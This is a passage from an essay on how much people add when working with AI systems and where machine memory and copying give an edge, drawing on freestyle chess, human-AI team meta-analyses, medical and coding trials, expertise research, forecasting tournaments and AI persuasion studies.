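Freestyle chess, which Althöfer and his student Timo Klaustermeyer introduced in 2004, removed almost all restrictions. According to Althöfer's *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, a team has a captain and any helpers it likes, including other people, books and programs. In 2005, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two New Hampshire amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, won a large freestyle tournament using three home computers. They won the final 2.5–1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse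 ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Kasparov based his formula about the value of a better process on this event.

The winners described how they worked in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, split the analysis between them, and compared different programs' evaluations of the most promising lines. They knew which kinds of position each program tended to misjudge. Stephen had also tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of online games. By the sixteenth move, the pair had more time on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. Later, they rejected the move that nearly all their programs preferred because another fitted their plan better.

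Cramton and Stephen were therefore weak players only in that they had low ratings. They had expert knowledge of openings and chess programs, which ratings do not measure. The final was also a very small test of only four games, of which the pair won one and drew three.

### What happened as the programs improved

Freestyle teams also faced powerful computers that played without human help. In 2005, two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Two years later, another 32-processor machine finished first among 112 entrants in a qualifying tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) credits the victory to Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the program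 Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master.

For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used Stockfish to compare the quality of the moves in these events. He analysed 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by programs in computer events of the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred moves. But their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the programs', and average mistake size is arguably the better measure of strength. Stockfish also spent 20 seconds or less on most moves, far less than the players had, so it may have failed to recognise some of their best moves.

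The best evidence from a direct contest comes from a 2014 tournament in which 30 entrants could choose each round whether to play as a centaur or let a program play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games between centaurs and programs, the centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59. Their score of 56 percent corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points, compared with the 200 or more that Althöfer had often added.

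The centaurs owed part of that lead to having White, which moves first and so has an advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54 percent, a lead of about 30 points. Chance alone could produce a lead of that size over 96 games. They won four games, lost four and drew 22 against the strongest opponent, a private program that ran on unusually powerful computers.

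Nickel thought a person could still help by managing the clock, comparing programs and choosing between moves that they rated equally. But the centaurs lost time by operating the programs by hand, and they sometimes entered the wrong move. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, argued that such mistakes and missed games affected the final table more than the praise for the tournament's quality suggested. A team of people led by Anson Williams won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

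In a 2017 tournament on the same site, the top of the table was even closer. After 20 rounds, an entrant listed as a program playing alone led with 11.5 points, and the best centaurs had 11. These figures come from an unofficial count by a participant, Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. He found that the site had sometimes recorded centaurs as programs and vice versa. Earlier in the event, he put the share of draws at 89 percent, compared with about 67 percent in 2014.

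Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, has gone the same way. In recent world championship finals, nearly every game has ended in a draw. The players try hard to win, but a good program rarely makes a mistake that another good program can exploit.

So many draws make a human contribution hard to detect. If 89 percent of games are drawn, a side that won all the rest would score 55.5 percent, a lead of only 38 Elo points. A person who added 10 points to a program's strength would score about 51.4 percent against the program alone, and it would take more than 500 games to distinguish that reliably from luck. A fair test would also give both sides the same software, computers and opening book, which the freestyle events did not do.

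The evidence suggests that by 2017, people added far less than they had in the 1990s, and perhaps nothing. Extra computing power could probably have replaced whatever they still added. A person who matches a program may not be contributing anything, because they can do so by playing whatever it recommends. An expert with a weaker program does worse. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster describes losing to Stockfish despite having Rybka's help.

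Programs have also taken over choosing between programs. Althöfer hoped in 1985 that a computer would eventually do this, and Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that one now does. Zahavy and colleagues trained a group of AlphaZero players with different styles in *Diversifying AI* (2023). Letting software pick the best player for each opening gained about 50 Elo points over a single AlphaZero, more than the centaurs' lead in 2014.

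### Teams in other fields

Chess is an extreme case, because the programs became so much better than people. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They combined 106 experiments, with 370 separate results, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They compared each team with whichever of the two did better alone:

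effect size = (team's average score − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

On average, teams of a person and an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better member's solo scores. The teams outscored people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but the person's help usually didn't improve on what the AI scored alone.

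Teams of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent.

Teams also did better at creating things, such as text and images (average effect 0.19), than at making decisions (−0.27). But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few used language models like today's. If AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, teams would now fall short more often.

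Some of the most careful trials of experts working with AI have been in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the same cases.

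The model diagnosed better than the doctors did, but they gained almost nothing from using it. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, said one reason was that many doctors treated it like a search engine and asked narrow questions, while few pasted in the whole case. The researchers had written a careful prompt for the model's solo attempt, so the comparison also measured how well people can prompt a model without training.

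A second trial by many of the same researchers was more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care, for example whether to start a drug that had both risks and benefits. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without it.

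People without medical training gained less. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave almost 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people who talked to the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever source they normally would. Some of those using the models left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion from several.

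### Why consulting differs from having it built in

A doctor who consults a language model has to realise that it might help, describe the case, read the reply, decide whether to believe it and fit it into what she already thinks. A mind with the same ability built in would skip most of those steps. In the trials, people lost information when they described the problem and again when they judged the answer.

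Judging the answer gets harder as the machine gets better. Suppose a person is right with probability h and a machine with probability m on a question that has two possible answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The machine is the one that is right in this share of the disagreements:

share = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

Based on the figures from the hotel reviews, the machine was right in 69 percent of its disagreements with people, so a person would have to choose correctly more often than that to improve on it. For the team to have scored 69 percent across all reviews, the people must have chosen correctly in only about 60 percent of disagreements. If the machine were right on 95 percent of all reviews, they would have to choose correctly in more than 94 percent of disagreements to improve on it.

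The person therefore has to know when the machine is wrong, which is a different skill from knowing the answer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) studied this with radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have them work together.

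People can also trust a machine too much. In a 2014 freestyle game that Nickel analyses, Erdogan Günes had a winning attack that depended on a rook sacrifice that would pay off ten moves later. Several programs rated the attack as a draw, so he chose an equal endgame instead. One of his opponent's programs had found the winning move while Günes was thinking. Stockfish needed about three minutes to find it on an ordinary computer, and Günes had spent three and a half minutes thinking.

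A program's best suggestions are often nearly the same. Althöfer's experiments suggest that the choice is easier if the program instead offers options that are both good and clearly different, as he argued it should. A person can then use her knowledge of what she wants to choose between them, without having to find a flaw in a long calculation.

### When the person becomes the slow part

Reading and judging also take time, which adds up when a machine produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers usually submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the changes go in. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) compared teams that used AI heavily with teams that used it little. Developers on the heavy-use teams completed 98 percent more pull requests, while the time spent in review rose 91 percent. The teams may have differed in other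 ways, and Faros AI benefits from interest in the problem because it sells software for tracking engineering teams, but the pattern is what we would expect if the number of reviewers stayed fixed.

Waiting times grow faster than the workload. If changes arrive at random and take varying times to review, then

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of the reviewer's time that is taken up. A reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives five has u = 0.5, so each change waits about as long as one review takes. If AI raises the number to nine a day, the wait is nine times as long. Above ten a day, the backlog never clears.

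The team can then review less carefully, make fewer changes, or have another AI review the work and accept the risk that it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Reviewing AI's work can cancel out the time it saves. METR (2025) ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading and correcting code they did not keep. Tools have since improved, and in February 2026 METR said that AI was probably speeding developers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect well because many developers refused to do some tasks without AI.

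### What experts learn from machines

Experts can also study a machine and then work better without it. The best evidence comes from professional Go, which has good records and where superhuman programs appeared suddenly, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. Move quality had barely changed for decades, then improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than the new moves played before.

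Chess players have improved too. Bilalić and colleagues (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that their rate of improvement followed advances in chess programs. Neither study was an experiment, and players had other reasons to improve, such as the internet, though the sudden change in Go is harder to explain in other ways.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess ideas that humans had not found. They searched AlphaZero's internal states for patterns associated with its choice of one plan over another. They kept the patterns that a second network could learn from examples and that did not already appear in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated each pattern, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All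 four did better on the new positions. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may have come from practice, but the results suggest that people can learn some of what machines know.

This helps experts learn ideas that machines were using a few years earlier, but it does not let them keep up with current machines, because each player has to learn separately and can learn only ideas that people can grasp. When AlphaZero favours a move because thousands of lines after it turn out slightly better, there may be no idea to teach. Human players have improved, but the programs remain much stronger.

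### What these tests leave out

The comparisons so far gave the person and the machine the same written problem. In the medical trials, somebody had already examined the patient, decided which complaints mattered and organized the results. Doctors do much of that work themselves, but the scores didn't measure their skill at it. The British trial suggests that this skill matters a great deal, since the models did far worse when ordinary people described the symptoms.

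The tests also had fixed goals. A chess player wants to win, but an 85-year-old patient may choose a treatment that lets her live at home over one that gives her a few more months in hospital. A machine could ask her what she wants, but she may tell a doctor she has known for years things she would not type into a form.

Being responsible for a decision can also affect how much people contribute to it. Althöfer describes a system that the German railways were introducing around 2000, in which a program might propose, for example, that one train not wait for another that was late. The station manager could overrule the program, but then had to type a short explanation. Accepting the proposal required none, so a busy manager had a good reason to accept it even when he suspected that the program was wrong.

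## How far does the advantage reach beyond games?

A chess player learns within hours whether a plan worked, and the plan will work just as well in the same position next year. A railway manager who accepts a program's advice not to hold a train may never learn whether he should have overruled it. These differences affect how much people learn from experience, so they should also affect how much an artificial mind gains from remembering every case or sharing cases among its copies.

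### Where experience makes experts

By the 1990s, psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to the professions each group had studied. Psychologists who studied decision-making had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same.

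Sotala reprints two lists in which Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants, livestock judges and chess masters did well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and knows by the next evening whether it rained. An intelligence analyst may get a different kind of question each time and never find out whether the answer was right.

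Kahneman and Klein reduce the difference to two conditions. The field must offer valid cues, meaning ones with a stable link to what happens next, and the expert must have a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives off signs before it collapses, even if a fire officer cannot name them. Public information about a company probably contains no such signs about its share price, because traders would already have acted on them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that the second condition depends on the first, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

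A field can be valid, meaning it has reliable patterns to learn, and still be full of uncertainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets the cards reliably favour.

Most professions include some tasks that experts do well and others that they do badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein think this is normal. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an artificial mind would have an edge in medicine or accounting as a whole.

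Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the next patients he suspected and his predictions kept coming true. A perfect memory would have given him a longer record of successes, and copies of him would have spread both the belief and the disease. To discover the mistake, someone needed to leave some of the suspected patients alone and see whether they fell ill.

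### How much practice explains

If experience matters less in some fields, pooling the experience of many copies should matter less there too. The broadest evidence comes from *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014), which combined 88 studies, with 11,135 participants, that compared people's hours of structured practice with how well they performed. The average correlation was 0.35, so practice accounted for about 12 percent (0.35 squared) of the differences in performance between people.

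The researchers later corrected some of their numbers. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the revised shares of performance differences that practice accounts for as 24 percent for games, 23 for music, 20 for sports, 5 for education and 1 for professions. The original analysis also grouped activities by how predictable they are. Practice accounted for 24 percent of the differences in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

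This fits the idea that practice helps most where the cues are reliable, but the figure for professions is weak evidence. It rests on only seven results from 321 people, and nobody can measure a manager's performance as precisely as a chess player's. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist who made deliberate practice famous, rejected 87 of the 88 studies because they did not meet his definition of deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had cited several of the same studies to support his own view.

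The figures also measure differences between people, so they are of little use for judging how much one person can improve. In an early study by Ericsson, a student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and increased the number he could recall from about 7 to 79. If everyone practised for 200 hours and improved that much, practice would account for none of the differences between them. A machine that pooled a thousand careers would have far more experience than anyone in these studies, so the small percentages do not limit what it could learn.

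Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed chess players in Buenos Aires and found that the practice needed to become a master ranged from about 3,000 hours to about 23,600. This variation favours copying, because a developer could train many versions of an artificial mind and continue with copies of the fastest learner, which a chess club cannot do with its members.

### When the pattern is missing

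The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes it possible to put numbers on what memory and copies can add. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes it as the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = 2(p − o)²

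where p is the forecast probability of "yes", and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if not. A forecaster who said 75 percent and was right scores 2 × 0.25², or 0.125. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5.

Suppose the available cues allow nothing better than a probability q. Over many such questions, the forecaster's score will average

average score = 2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

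The second part is zero when the forecaster reports exactly q, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. The first part remains whatever the forecaster does.

In a town where it rains on 70 percent of days and nobody has any instruments, the best possible average score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. A forecaster who remembers only the last 30 days will estimate the 70 percent slightly wrong, which worsens her score by about 0.014 on average. A perfect memory of a thousand years would improve her score by only that 0.014. A million copies that all forecast 70 percent would also score 0.42.

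Now suppose somebody invents a barometer. On three days out of four, it shows that the chance of rain is 90 percent, and on the others that it is 10 percent. The best possible score falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. The instrument has improved the forecast 17 times as much as unlimited memory did. (The example treats each day as independent, which real weather is not.)

Sotala, citing Shanteau, describes weather forecasting as a field that had almost no objective cues and relied mostly on guesswork until modern theory made it much more valid. He concludes that a field's validity depends partly on the abilities of whoever works in it. A more capable mind might find usable cues where people see none.

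His best example is personality. Programs given only people's Facebook likes produced personality profiles slightly more accurate than those produced by the people's own friends. No friend could have compared the likes of thousands of strangers, so exact records of many people probably helped. But the pattern already existed in the data, and the program found it because it had enough examples.

Software also has an advantage in judgement because it is consistent. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In 1970, according to Kahneman and Klein, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test with 11 scales. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how much weight that person gave each scale. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians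 they imitated.

Each formula contained only its clinician's own judgement, without the day-to-day inconsistency, so this is an unusually clean case of what software adds when the quality of thought is equal. A language model benefits less because its random sampling makes it inconsistent too, but an operator can average many runs. As early as 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple statistical rules beat clinicians and similar judges in almost every case, and any hospital could have used such a rule cheaply on paper.

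### Forecasting world events

Forecasting politics and economics is the best test outside games, because it can be scored and people have long doubted that anyone can do it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-term predictions for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the nature of the task. They doubt that anyone could say what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

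Tetlock and his colleagues then tried shorter-term questions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, in which five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. A typical question was whether Robert Mugabe would stop being president of Zimbabwe by a certain date. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers in probability, put some of them in teams, and moved the best 2 percent into teams of "superforecasters".

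According to Sotala, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 65 percent would score about 0.25, and one who always gave it 57 percent would score about 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, which corresponds to about 81 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from easier questions, because new questions had replaced the old ones.

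Luck alone does not explain the superforecasters' success. If it did, most of them would have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that this did not happen in either of two years.

Their 300-day forecasts also beat other participants' 100-day ones over all four years of the tournament, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Since everyone could read the same news, most people must have been missing useful cues that were available at 300 days. This weakens the argument that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. AI Impacts cautions that this three-to-one ratio may not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather goes stale in days while information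 about the climate lasts for decades.

Teamwork is the closest human equivalent to sharing among copies. In the first year, teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than individuals with similar training, and in the second year, 0.02 to 0.08 better. Copies of one model would save the time that team members spend reading the same background and writing to each other, but they would be much less varied than a human team.

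*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, corrects the well-known claim that superforecasters beat professional analysts by 30 percent. The claim comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which tested a forecasting project's best method of combining many people's forecasts, not the superforecasters themselves. The review found surprisingly few direct comparisons of experts with skilled generalists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

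AI forecasters need to be tested on events that have not happened yet, because a model may remember the outcomes of past events from its training. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with a regular supply of new questions. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. ForecastBench's scale is half as long as the tournament's, so always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

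Contests run by the forecasting website Metaculus had similar results. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters still had a clear lead over the best programs. Models have improved a lot since then, so that lead has probably shrunk or disappeared.

Even a draw would be informative, because the models in these contests have read far more than any forecaster, and their developers can run as many copies as they can afford. Yet models have closed the gap gradually, as better ones came out, rather than overtaking people as soon as they could answer the questions. This suggests that wide reading and copying don't produce accurate forecasts by themselves, and that the models lacked judgement. Copying has a clearer effect on the amount of work done. In the original ForecastBench study, models answered 1,000 questions, while the human forecasters took on 200.

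### Learning from records and learning by doing

Hibbard's objection that knowledge comes from slow interaction with the world is weakest where people have already done the interacting and kept good records. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on 39 years of global weather data. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecasting system on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. GraphCast learned from measurements that thousands of people had made over decades, and no human forecaster could study them all.

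Weather forecasting is probably the strongest case outside games for exact records and parallel study. Forecasters do the same task every day, with objective results and quick feedback, all features that Shanteau linked to good expert performance. Meteorologists can run the forecasting model too, so they share the benefit.

Laboratory work is different because much of the skill is manual. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, including growing cells. One group could consult the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second completed the core series, a difference of one person.

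The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though chance could explain the gap. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models were useless, and the completion rates were too low to reveal a moderate benefit.

The models' store of knowledge could have helped with anything written in a manual, but the internet group had the manuals too. Copying could not have made much difference, since a novice consulting a hundred copies would still have only one pair of hands. Direct sharing might have helped a lot if the learner had been a machine. A technician can't copy a feel for handling cells into a beginner, but a laboratory robot could in principle load what another robot had learned. The trial tested people who consulted a model, so it provides no evidence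 about robots, and newer models may give better help.

Research on AI needs experiments too, but they run on a computer and finish quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers that people had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The people who wrote those papers assessed the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

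Two cases are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Still, succeeding at engineering but failing at research looks like the mixed expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe. A program either runs or crashes, so a model can practise engineering millions of times with instant feedback. Other researchers judge whether a finding is convincing or worth having, and their opinions arrive slowly and are harder to learn from.

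A lack of memory probably doesn't explain the failures, since a model has probably absorbed far more papers than the people who rejected its work. More copies would have produced more candidate papers, but the agents had no equivalent of a proof checker to pick out a good one. Thought-sharing might help most, if it could transfer the original researchers' sense of what makes a result worth reporting. At present, the only way to give a model that sense is to train it on many examples of their judgement.

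### Persuading people

On Shanteau's account, persuasion should be a bad field for expertise because it depends on human behaviour. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Neither result contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines would do little better than trained people, which was only about persuading people to act against their own interests.

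Earlier experiments point to a possible cause. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and another group of colleagues had language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence. A model can produce a relevant figure on almost any subject in a second or two, while a canvasser on a doorstep can use only the few she remembers. Recall is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, although the models' recall was not exact. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

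Pooled learning may also have contributed. In the 2025 experiments, extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, partly by teaching them which replies had worked in earlier conversations. Persuasion suits this kind of learning because a short conversation ends with a measurable change of opinion or a donation, and researchers can repeat it thousands of times. A canvasser gets similar feedback at every door, but she visits perhaps a few dozen in an evening and learns almost nothing from her colleagues' visits.

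Copying cannot explain why one conversation was more persuasive than another, since each person talked to a single copy. But copying would matter to a charity that wanted to use the system to canvass a million homes, because hiring enough good canvassers would be very hard, while every copy would be equally good.
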